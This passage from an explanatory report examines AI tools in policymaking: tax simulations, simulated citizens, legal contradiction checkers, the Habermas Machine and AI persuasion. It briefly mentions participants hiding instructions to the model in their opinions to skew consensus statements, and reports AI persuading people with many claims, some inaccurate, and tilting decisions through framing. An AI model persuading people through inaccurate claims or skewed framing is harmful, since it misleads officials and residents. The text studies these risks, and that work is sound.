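| High tax | 22, 24, 28 | 74 | 0.92 | 68 | 22 |

Moderate tax scores highest on equality times total income, no tax on total income alone, and high tax on the poorest worker's income. The simulation would predict the same incomes for each tax level whichever measure was used. In this example, equality times total income always equals twice the poorest income plus the middle one, so an extra coin for the richest worker adds nothing to the score. A minister who approved "equality times productivity" because it sounded balanced might not have intended that.

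The same reversal occurred in the actual simulation. Saez's taxes always scored higher than a stylised version of the US federal income tax on the other measure, an average of the workers' welfare that gives more weight to those with low incomes. The US taxes often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) warn in the preprint of *The AI Economist* that somebody could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and hide this behind the results of an AI system. That would be values laundering, and it would not require falsifying any predictions.

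### Simulated citizens

A language model can also stand in for the residents. In the best-known test, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and predicted that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the famous result of 85% is the simulation's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers two weeks later.

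The ratio makes weak predictions look strong. In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Predicting the most common answer for everybody would be right 59.3% of the time, which gives a ratio of 75% (59.3 divided by 79.5). Simulations based only on details such as age, race and politics were right only slightly more often, at 60.4%. Simulations based on both the interviews and people's answers to other survey questions were right 72.8% of the time.

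*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. The researchers built "digital twins", simulations of particular people based on each person's answers to more than 500 questions, and compared the twins with their human counterparts on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The correlation between the two averaged 0.20, where 1 would mean that the twins ranked people perfectly and 0 that they did no better than chance. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which the researchers calculate is roughly as accurate as estimating the human average by asking ten people.

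The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found the same problem. The spread of answers was 70% as wide as the real one in simulations based on demographic details, and 87% as wide in those based on interviews and surveys. A council that relied on simulated residents would tend to underestimate how many people hold strong views on either side.

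Accuracy also differs between groups. Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The best simulator in *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reached a correlation of 0.37 over all 1,392 respondents, but only 0.22 among liberals and 0.17 among conservatives. More detailed information about each person helps. In the study by Park and colleagues, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7 once the model had the interviews and surveys. The remaining gap was no larger than the difference in how consistently those groups repeat their own answers. But a town that interviews its residents for two hours each could ask them about the flood plans at the same time, so the expense makes sense only if officials will reuse the interviews for many later questions.

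Errors in the same direction are the most dangerous for a government, because a larger sample does not cancel them. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more favourable than their human counterparts to regulating fees and surcharges, and more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare for everyone. Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean to the left or right in their simulations, so the bias may depend on the subject or the set-up. A ministry could not know in advance whether a simulation of its own proposal would be biased.

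*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated publics are more polarised than real ones and vary too little within each party, and that adding random noise to the answers does not help. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compared a purpose-built simulator with simpler alternatives on questions withheld from its training. About 4.5% of the simulator's predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real results. The share was 5.1% for a conventional statistical model and 5.6% when the national figure was used for everyone. The simulator was more accurate, but a published average achieved most of the same accuracy.

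The third study addressed the concern that a model may only be repeating survey results from its training data. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions in a survey of the Baltimore area before anyone had answered them. The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well (0.71) and predicted very well which ones would divide city from county residents (0.88). It could not predict which would divide conservatives from liberals (0.08), but the two groups differed so little on these mostly local matters that even random halves of the real sample agreed only weakly (0.35).

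Some individual predictions were far off. The simulated residents rated finding an equivalent home between "somewhat" and "very" difficult, while real residents rated it between "a little" and "somewhat" difficult. That error would matter to a council considering relocation. Bafna and colleagues recommend using simulation to choose which questions to ask people. The polling company Gallup also sees value in testing questions this way, but says it will never present simulated responses as human ones.

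The evidence is weakest on behaviour, which matters most for policy. Park and colleagues also had participants play economic games for real money, and no simulation predicted their choices better than assuming everyone makes the average choice. Adding interviews and surveys did not help. In five experiments, the best-informed simulations ranked the effects almost perfectly but overstated their size by a median factor of 4.9. If that holds more widely, the town could use simulated residents to choose the more persuasive of two leaflets, but not to estimate how many households either would persuade to move.

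### Combining ratings, costs and simulated harm

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, took the next step and let software recommend measures. Their subject was the harm that generative AI could do in the news media, for example through political manipulation. Members of the public had proposed the measures, 31 of them for political manipulation alone, which makes more than two billion possible combinations. The program searched for the set with the highest score:

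Score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × participants' preference

Participants had rated how strongly they agreed with each measure and how much priority it deserved. The research team, which includes specialists in law, policy and journalism, estimated the costs and marked some measures as unworkable. To estimate harm reduction, a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force, and a second model rated how severe and widespread the harm was before and after. The second model's severity ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with those of human raters. The weights α, β and γ are for policymakers to choose, and the recommendations depend heavily on them:

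| Weight on harm reduction, cost and preference | Measures recommended, on average | Fall in rated severity, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1 | 1.28 |
| ¼, ½, ¼ | 2 | 1.42 |
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 5 | 1.58 |
| ½, 0, ½ | 7 | 1.73 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 |

A policymaker who considers only harm gets eleven recommended measures, while one who gives every criterion equal weight gets one. When cost had no weight, two-thirds of the runs recommended at least one measure that the experts considered unworkable. Barnett and colleagues conclude that expert assessment is necessary and suggest excluding measures that experts consider unworkable from the start.

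A strength of this method is that it makes people choose the weights openly, but the formula also contains choices that the weights do not show. It adds up the costs of all the measures in a set but averages the participants' ratings. Participants rated openness about AI in news stories at 19.7 out of 21, with a cost of 1, and more user control over social media feeds at 14.7, with a cost of 1.75. Adding the second measure to the first raises the cost to 2.75 and lowers the preference score to 17.2, even though participants liked both. The researchers chose averaging so that the program would not simply select everything, and this helps explain why equal weights produce such short lists. Equal weights are not neutral either, because the researchers rescaled each component by how much it varied across 1,000 random sets of measures. An equal weight therefore treats a typical variation in cost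 as equivalent to a typical variation in harm, though nobody compared the two to choose that rate.

The harm ratings have a more basic limit, because the human raters judged how harmful a story seemed. The model's agreement with them shows that it can imitate that judgement, but not that a policy measure would work outside the story. Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived harm reduction, and they offer the method as a way to decide which policy measures deserve a proper evaluation.

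### Forecasting

Forecasters estimate the probability of a stated event without simulating a population. The best, often called superforecasters, have a record of consistently accurate predictions. Pérez-Ortiz (2024) reviewed how AI compared in *From Prediction to Foresight*. AI had done well for over a decade on narrow tasks such as weather prediction. On questions about society, politics, the economy and science, language models were approaching the accuracy of human forecasters but had not surpassed it, although combined forecasts from several models had sometimes matched it. In one study, people who used a language model as an assistant forecast 23% more accurately. These results predate the models of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to whether people or AI would forecast better now.

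Even an AI system that beat every superforecaster on such questions would be predicting what will happen, but the council needs to know what would happen under each plan. The council could ask for the expected flood deaths if the town chooses retreat, but if the town builds the wall instead, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. The forecast can also mislead, because forecasters who believe the town would retreat only after a disastrous flood will rightly expect many deaths in the futures where it retreats, even if retreating saves lives.

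### When the policy changes the people

The effects of a policy are harder to predict than the weather, partly because people respond to the policy. Past data reflect how people behaved under the old rules, and new rules may change that behaviour. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. Suppose the town's records show 200 households on the flood plain, and the council offers a fixed payment to each household that leaves. Landlords now have a reason to split houses into flats before the deadline. Past records could not show this response, because there was no payment to collect. Citizens simulated by language models have the same weakness, since the models learn from text that people wrote under existing rules.

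Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist escapes the critique because its workers adapt to every new tax. This is true inside the simulation, and it matters because a standard estimate can miss part of the workers' response. When the researchers estimated from past taxes and incomes how strongly the workers responded to tax, they got 0.87, but Saez's formula gave the best results when they assumed a figure of about 3. The gap arose largely because the workers traded with one another, which the standard estimate ignores. But the workers can adapt only through actions that a programmer has given them. They cannot hide income from the planner, for example, so the simulation predicts no tax evasion at any tax rate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point more generally, noting that the ranking of the learned taxes holds only if people have no responses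 outside the modelled actions. The AI Economist therefore escapes only one form of the problem, and the claim does not extend to real taxpayers.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Pérez-Ortiz warns that a forecast may become a self-fulfilling prophecy by influencing officials, markets or the public. This could happen on the street of ten households, in the version where one household leaves and the rest stay, if residents act on the number of departures the town predicts. One household would leave if the town forecast one departure, and all ten would leave if it forecast ten. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy gives the analyst no reason to prefer one, and her choice of which to publish would determine how many households leave.

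Lastly, an untried policy has no results to compare with a prediction. Bafna and colleagues could check their predictions because a survey followed, but the town will carry out only one plan and may wait decades for a severe flood. Success on familiar cases is weak reassurance about a new policy, because the model may have learned the familiar results in training. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins tend to stick with a preselected option, as people do. The twins showed the effect strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one, and the researchers suspect that the model had picked up the classic result in training.

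### What better models could fix

Several of these limits should shrink. A smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' interviews and answers closed a median of 69% of the gap between crude simulations and real people on eight kinds of distortion, compared with 54% for Opus 5.5 without such training. Programmers can add tax evasion or subdivided houses to a simulation once somebody has thought of them. The lack of outcomes needs a different remedy, a pilot, which the British probation reform never had. If the town first offered relocation payments on two streets, it could see how real families respond and correct the simulation before extending the offer.

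Even a simulator that predicted every worker's income under every tax without error would not settle what to optimise. It would fill in the table of three schedules perfectly, but the best schedule would still depend on whether the government wanted the highest total, the highest product or the best position for the poorest worker. Software could try to infer the objective from people's votes, but somebody would have to decide whose votes to count and how to combine them. The council therefore needs to see the objective before the search begins, written as a formula with examples of the trade-offs it implies, because the software will already have made those trade-offs by the time it recommends a policy.

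## Finding contradictions in laws, plans and budgets

Any plan the town prefers has to fit planning law, the budget and the council's existing promises. Checking this is tedious, so officials have good reason to hand the work to software. But people call four different problems "contradictions", and only three of them can be errors that are evident from the text alone.

Two rules may be impossible to obey together. Suppose one of the town's bylaws requires solid fences along the river and another requires every fence on the flood plain to let water through. A homeowner in both zones must break one of them. Figures may not add up, as when the relocation budget lists costs of £12 million, £9 million and £6 million but a total of £25 million. A plan may promise more than the council can deliver, such as moving 200 households within two years when its housing office can handle only 40 a year.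 And two aims may be hard to achieve together, such as keeping neighbours together and moving people away from the water.

Conflicting rules, wrong totals and unworkable plans each give an official a reason to look for a mistake, though they sometimes have an innocent explanation. Courts often let a later rule override an earlier one, or a specific rule override a general one, and the council may be about to hire more housing staff. Competing aims alone don't suggest a mistake, because a council that moves only the lowest street may have deliberately decided how much of each aim to give up.

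Commentators often confuse trade-offs with contradictions. Rowley's *Why fear AI when it can flag up biased, contradictory policies* cites a commitment to fight climate change and a reluctance to make lifestyle sacrifices as an example of contradictory aims. Holding both may be hypocritical, but it may also reflect a view about how much sacrifice a given cut in emissions is worth. If software wrongly reported such a trade-off as an error, the only way to correct it would be to abandon one of the aims.

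### Extracting, pairing and checking

In a typical system, a language model first turns each provision into a short claim about who must do what, where, when and with what exceptions. The system then selects pairs of claims to compare, and the model classifies each pair as conflicting or compatible. Finally, a person reads the flagged provisions in full and decides whether the conflict is real.

Extraction is harder for laws than for ordinary prose, because a provision's meaning often depends on text elsewhere. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes a chapter of San Francisco's code in which one section defines terms for the whole chapter. The paper's search system, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), therefore attaches to each passage the relevant definitions and headings, and any surrounding text needed to complete its sentences. Without that context,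 software might report a conflict between two bylaws that define "fence" differently and never apply to the same structure.

The number of pairs causes a bigger problem, because even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when few pairs conflict. A code of 1,000 provisions contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Suppose that 100 of them conflict, and that the software catches 95% of conflicts (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of compatible pairs (its specificity). It will flag 95 real conflicts and 1% of the other 499,400 pairs, which is about 4,994 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct.

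A lawyer who needs five minutes per flag could still check all 5,089 in about 424 hours, whereas checking every pair would take more than 41,000. But someone who finds 98 false alarms in every 100 flags is likely to stop reading carefully. For half of the flags to be correct, specificity would have to be about 99.98%, so comparing fewer pairs is usually easier.

Suppose a filter keeps only pairs that concern the same subject, and that this leaves 5,000 pairs containing 90 of the 100 conflicts.

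| Pairs compared | Specificity | Real conflicts flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 499,500 | 99% | 95 | 4,994 | 1.9% |
| 5,000 on the same subject | 99% | 86 | 49 | 64% |
| 5,000 on the same subject | 95% | 86 | 246 | 26% |

The last row allows for the fact that provisions on the same subject are probably harder to tell apart. Even then, the flags are far more reliable than before. However, the filter discards ten real conflicts before the model sees them, most likely those between provisions that use different words for the same thing. A council can also reduce the number of pairs by checking only new provisions. A bylaw of 20 provisions makes 20,000 pairs with the existing 1,000, and at 99% specificity these would produce about 200 false alarms.

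### Tests on legal text

Researchers have built several benchmarks for this task, with different criteria for success. In one test from *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a model reads a legal document and answers only yes or no to whether it contains any discrepancy. A model can answer correctly by misreading a harmless clause when the real contradiction is elsewhere in the document. In another test, the model must say whether a document contradicts itself or American law. A tool can find a self-contradiction from the document alone, but it needs the relevant statutes to find a conflict with the law.

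*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) sets a stricter standard, although it covers evidence in environmental enforcement cases, not legislation. A model must list exactly the right contradictions, such as mismatched dates or sampling points, and explain each one. If the evidence is consistent, reporting any contradiction counts as a failure. This suits tasks where false alarms are the main problem.

Testers also need to know the right answers, which are hard to establish for long legal texts. *LegalWiz* (2025) addresses this by generating legal-style documents with contradictions planted within or between them. Testers can then measure sensitivity, but a test set in which contradictions are common can't show how useful the flags would be in a real code. With the accuracy assumed above, about 99% of the software's flags would be correct if half of the test pairs conflicted, but fewer than 2% would be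 correct in the town's code.

*LegalWiz* also warns that models given conflicting sources often merge them into one answer without resolving the conflict. An official who asks for a summary of the two fence bylaws might therefore get one that hides the conflict, so the search for contradictions should come before the summary.

### The Estonian gambling tax

In December 2025 Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, voted to cut the online gambling tax gradually from 6% to 4%. The wording for 2026 covered only "skill games" and left out games of chance, so online casinos owed nothing. The newsletter modparl, in *From Slip-Up to Solution*, puts the cost at about €2 million a month.

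Tanel Tein, a leading sponsor of the bill, said a finance ministry comment added the term "skill games" in September, a correction removed it in November, and it was back in the version for the second reading. He blamed ministry officials, while the finance minister blamed parliament and said the bill had skipped the usual approval rounds, according to ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*.

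Accounts differ on whether AI discovered the error. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, credits a "mistake finder" built by a member of the public. SBC News' *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax* (2026) says an opposition member of parliament, Aivar Kokk, disclosed it. Assodigitale's *Estonia scopre un vuoto fiscale sui casinò online*, which relays an article in WIRED, says a gambling operator's lawyer spotted it first. Luukas Ilves, a former government chief information officer, gave the text to the AI models Claude and Gemini after seeing the news. Both identified the problem at once, and he built the mistake finder afterwards.

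Ilves's test suggests that a check before the vote could have caught the error. We can learn little from it about false alarms, because he already knew that the answer to his question was yes. His later tool, Apsakaleidja, gives some idea of them. ERR News' *Estonian prime minister recommends parliament use AI to check bills* describes how it reads draft bills from the parliament's website and looks for inconsistent terms, broken cross-references, arithmetic errors, impossible dates and mismatches between a bill and its explanatory memorandum. According to Assodigitale, it rated 102 of 112 bills (91%) as high risk. That rating would be little help to a committee deciding which bill to read first.

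Ilves calls the tool a rough beta, admits that some of its "high risk" findings are "very pedantic", and notes that it doesn't yet compare bills with existing law. Even so, officials have told him they used it to find and correct new mistakes. Many pedantic findings are tolerable, because 424 hours of a lawyer's time would cost far less than one month of the missing tax.

The Estonian error was easy to resolve once people had seen it, because nobody had to choose between competing values. A government could deliberately tax skill games and exempt casinos, so the wording was a mistake only because the legislators had meant something else. Tein could point to earlier drafts and to another part of the same law that taxes all types of gambling, and even a gambling operator's lawyer agreed that the exemption was a clerical error.

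The repair was still slow and incomplete. The new amendment applied only from March. ERR News' *Casinos voluntarily pay €500,000 in donations after tax error* reports that gambling companies had by then donated about €497,000, while the estimated loss over two months was €4 million. According to SBC News (2026), the parliament's administration dismissed the official who made the error, although its director told reporters that other circumstances also contributed.

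### Sorting amendments and pruning the law

The Italian Senate uses AI at an earlier stage, to cope with large numbers of amendments. Stokel-Walker reports that the software clusters similar proposals, spots overlaps and flags possible filibustering, so that staff can compare the substance faster. Clustering narrows the pairs to check, since two amendments to the same clause are more likely to conflict than two picked at random. Flagging a filibuster is different because it involves guessing at motive. An opposition party that files 50 versions of one amendment, each with a different tax rate, may be stalling or looking for a rate that the majority will accept.

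STARA has better evidence of accuracy than any of these tools, partly because its task is simpler. A user describes one type of provision, a keyword filter reduces the code to several thousand candidates, and a language model checks each candidate against the description. Because STARA doesn't compare provisions with each other, the work grows with the number of provisions rather than the number of pairs.

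*Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) reports that in San Francisco, whose laws run to about 16 million words, STARA helped to identify all 111 city commissions that officials already knew about and 33 more. In federal law, it found 514 criminal statutes that were missing from the most comprehensive earlier survey. Finding every known commission is good evidence that the tool misses little, though commissions that officials didn't know about may be harder to find. False positives are harder to measure because, as with the Cochrane reviews, the earlier human lists are incomplete. Stanford RegLab's *STARA Datasets* warns users to expect some false positives and to check important entries against the statutes.

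The city then used STARA to find every report that its laws require departments to write. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025) puts the number at 528, of which 488 could be amended. The City Attorney's Office asked the departments which of these were obsolete, redundant or no longer useful, and proposed deleting 140 and modifying 34. One of the 140 was about newspaper racks, all of which the city had already removed.

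Deciding whether a report still serves a useful purpose takes more than knowing that the racks are gone. It takes judgement, and the department that has to write the report has a reason to say it is no longer useful. The City Attorney describes consulting departments but doesn't mention consulting the residents or journalists who might read the reports. However, the proposal left 64% of the amendable requirements unchanged, including reports on how departments spend money, and the decision went to the city's elected Board of Supervisors.

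In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting body, planned to run an AI tool over about 200,000 US federal regulations and expected to mark about half of them for deletion, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which draws on Washington Post reporting. At the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the tool recommended whether to keep, delete or partly delete each rule. Attorneys were to review the recommendations and staff were to make the final decision, according to documents that FedScoop obtained.

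HUD had used the tool on 1,083 regulatory sections in under two weeks. One employee said it had made several errors, which is concerning but doesn't give an error rate. The guide for reviewers, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), puts each section on a row of a spreadsheet and says the focus is on deletions. Its first step is to determine whether a statute requires the section. Software can help with that, but a rule that no statute requires may still prevent discrimination or fraud, so the answer doesn't settle whether to delete it.

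Both governments left the final decision to people, but San Francisco arrived at its figure of 36% after asking departments about the individual reports, while DOGE set a target of 50% in advance. That target gives reviewers a reason to accept doubtful recommendations to delete rules. It also rests on a judgement about how much regulation is too much, which did not come from analysing the individual rules.

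### When consistent people form an inconsistent council

Some contradictions arise although nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three councillors vote separately on three statements about the flood wall:

| | The river will flood | If it will flood, we should build | We should build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor B | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor C | No | Yes | No |
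| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor's views are consistent. B expects a flood but thinks the wall is the wrong response, while C would build the wall if a flood were coming but doesn't expect one. Yet the council as a whole has declared that the river will flood, that it should build the wall if the river will flood, and that it should not build the wall.

In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group verdicts on logically connected statements like these if it meets three conditions: it accepts any consistent opinions the members may hold, it counts all members equally, and it decides each statement only by the votes on that statement, using the same standard for every statement. Requiring unanimity would avoid the contradiction, but in this case the council would then reach no verdict on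 any of the statements.

Software can find the conflict, but it has to check the council's three verdicts together, because any two of them are compatible. "The river will flood" and "we should not build" clash only when combined with the third verdict, which links flooding to building. Checking every set of three in a code of 1,000 provisions would take more than 166 million comparisons, so a practical tool would first gather the council's resolutions on one subject and translate them into logical form. It could then test the four combinations of whether the river will flood and whether the council should build, and report that none of them makes all three verdicts true.

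To remove the contradiction, the council must overrule one of its majorities. If it treats the votes on the first two statements as binding, it builds the wall, although two of the three councillors oppose building. If it keeps the vote against building, it must reject either its forecast or its view of what a flood would require. A program that changed the record to remove the contradiction would therefore decide whether the town gets a wall, and so would an official who chose the procedure after seeing the votes. The procedure also gives councillors a reason to misreport their views. If the first two votes bind the council, B can block the wall by voting that the river won't flood, which B doesn't believe.

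Evidence can sometimes help, because the first statement is a factual premise. Suppose better forecasts convince C that the river will flood. C can then no longer consistently hold both of C's other views. If C now supports the wall, the council has a consistent majority for building it. If C decides that a flood would not justify a wall, the council has a consistent majority against building it. The forecast removes the contradiction either way, but whether the town builds depends on which view C gives up.

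## Generating arguments and drafting common positions

Once the councillors know where their views clash, they have to argue about which to give up. A language model can make the best case for each plan, argue against the plan the council already favours, or draft a statement that supporters of the wall and supporters of retreat can both accept.

Software can already build an elaborate case. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for competitive policy debate, in which one team proposes a policy and another opposes it. The program searches a large collection of debate evidence, drafts a case and corrects it. Its developers report that expert debate coaches preferred its arguments. But coaches judge what would win a debate, and a winning case may leave out the fact a council most needs.

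A good objection gives the council something to check. If the objection is that the wall's pumps would stop in a power cut, a councillor can ask the engineer whether they would. A model can also produce endless objections that apply to every plan, such as that residents may lose confidence in the council. The council can safely discard any objection that counts equally against all its options.

Drafting a common statement is harder to judge, because people have to accept the result.

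### The Habermas Machine

The best-known test of this is by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. A group of about five people discussed a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in a round of roughly 15 minutes:

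1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model drafted many candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select statements for the group.
5. The participants ranked those statements themselves, and the same rule picked a winner.
6. Each person privately criticised the winner, and the system used the criticisms to write revised statements.
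7. The participants ranked the revised statements, then chose between the original winner and the revised one.

The third and fourth steps together simulate an election. The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and found that this election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. The voting rule also stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.

Choosing a voting rule is a value choice. Suppose five residents of the invented town would give three draft statements these marks out of ten:

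| Draft statement | Marks | Total | Lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall | 9, 9, 8, 2, 1 | 29 | 1 |
| Build a lower wall and pay households that choose to leave | 7, 7, 7, 8, 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Protect everyone from floods, after proper consultation | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 | 6 |

Three of the five residents prefer "build the wall" to either alternative, so a rule based on majority comparisons selects it. A rule that maximises total satisfaction selects the lower wall, and one that protects the least satisfied resident selects the last draft, which commits the town to almost nothing. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Habermas Machine combines rankings, while an earlier system tried rules of the other two kinds. It notes that designers could also adjust the rule to amplify minority voices. Whoever sets the rule therefore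 partly decides what counts as common ground before the residents write anything.

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, 439 of them worked in groups of six, each with a randomly chosen member as mediator. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. This lead over amateur mediators was modest, and the comparison left out the round of criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings of how fairly the statements summarised the opinions did not differ significantly between the machine and the mediators.

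The machine also reduced division. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. Mediation therefore had an effect that exposure to other views did not, but the effect may not be specific to AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The machine's clearest advantage is speed, since it drafts a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

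People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, but participants' views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

A demographically representative "virtual citizens' assembly" of 200 people met for three one-hour sessions. Support for easing asylum policy rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused such shifts. Citizens' assemblies are supposed to let people change their minds, but they normally hear expert testimony first, and this one did not. The machine does not check facts, so a misinformed group could agree on a misinformed statement. A council that used the machine to find out what residents want would also be measuring opinions that the procedure had helped to change.

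### Scale, participation and consensus

The team that built the machine also ran these tests. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues were still setting out the steps needed to get from current capabilities to practical use in public decisions. They hope to include far more people than an ordinary assembly can. The 2024 groups had at most five participants, but the researchers expected newer models to handle hundreds.

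Evidence from other systems suggests that minority views could suffer at that scale. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested several language models on summarising 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model was worse at representing people who considered themselves in the minority than at representing everyone else. Those models had no simulated election to correct them, so the Habermas Machine might do better. Participants can also skew a consensus statement by hiding instructions to the model in their opinions, although *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that defences substantially reduce the problem. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that some groups may be much less willing to accept AI mediation. If they don't take part, the statement will reflect only the remaining participants' common ground.

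Some critics reject the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never claimed deliberation should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can set out a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". That is reasonable, but training software to maximise endorsement favours wording like the last draft in the table, which nobody dislikes because it settles nothing. A council that wants to see the disagreement could use Pol.is, an online platform where people vote on short statements and software shows which groups agree on what.

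*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because many participants lack the time to read and write. This would save time, but people in the 2024 experiments converged because they reconsidered their positions. A resident who sends a representative doesn't do that, and may not recognise the compromise as hers.

### How far generated arguments move people

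An official who asks a model for the best case for a plan may come to believe it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that measured how strong this effect can be. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the position again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

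| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points, relative to the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this did not significantly improve their results.

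The coached debaters were at a disadvantage mostly because they produced less text. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the debaters vanished. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 sets of conversations, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Because this is a correlation between averages, and length, speed and claims all changed together, the experiment does not prove that making more claims made the AI more persuasive. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were inaccurate.

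In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence. In a follow-up survey five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on giving had also disappeared.

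The fading would not help a council that votes the week after it reads the arguments. But the participants were paid strangers in a live chat, and councillors reading a memo may respond differently. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

### Tilting a decision without a false statement

A brief can influence a vote even if every sentence in it is true. The town's analysts estimate that the wall would avert 8 deaths and displace no households, while retreat would avert 12 deaths and displace 200 households. One brief could say that retreat averts 50% more deaths than the wall, and another that it displaces 50 households for each extra death averted. A writer could put the displaced households on the first page and the deaths in an annex. She could also write that engineers "expect" the wall to avert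 8 deaths and that retreat "could" avert 12, although the two estimates are equally uncertain.

Leaving out an option can do more than any choice of words. Suppose there is a mixed plan, at the same cost as the others, that protects most of the flood plain with a wall and relocates the 40 most exposed households. It would avert 10 deaths. Measured in displacements, the three councillors with different switching rates value the plans as follows:

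| Displacements accepted per death averted | Wall | Mixed plan | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 120 | 110 | −20 |
| 60 | 480 | 560 | 520 |
| 150 | 1,200 | 1,460 | 1,600 |

If the brief covers only the wall and retreat, retreat wins by two votes to one. If it also covers the mixed plan, that plan beats each of the others by two votes to one. Leaving out the mixed plan changes the decision, though a fact-checker would find no error in the brief. Even an unbiased model will leave it out if an official asks only for a comparison of the wall with retreat.

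*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) warns that human approval can become a formality when a system supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default recommendation. It also argues that models carry values from their training and from company decisions, which users may mistake for neutral information. The article calls for research and acknowledges that there is little direct evidence yet of people handing over consequential decisions in this way. Hackenburg and colleagues add that AI companies could give one side of a contest an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have the same access to the models.

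### Commissioning a case for every side

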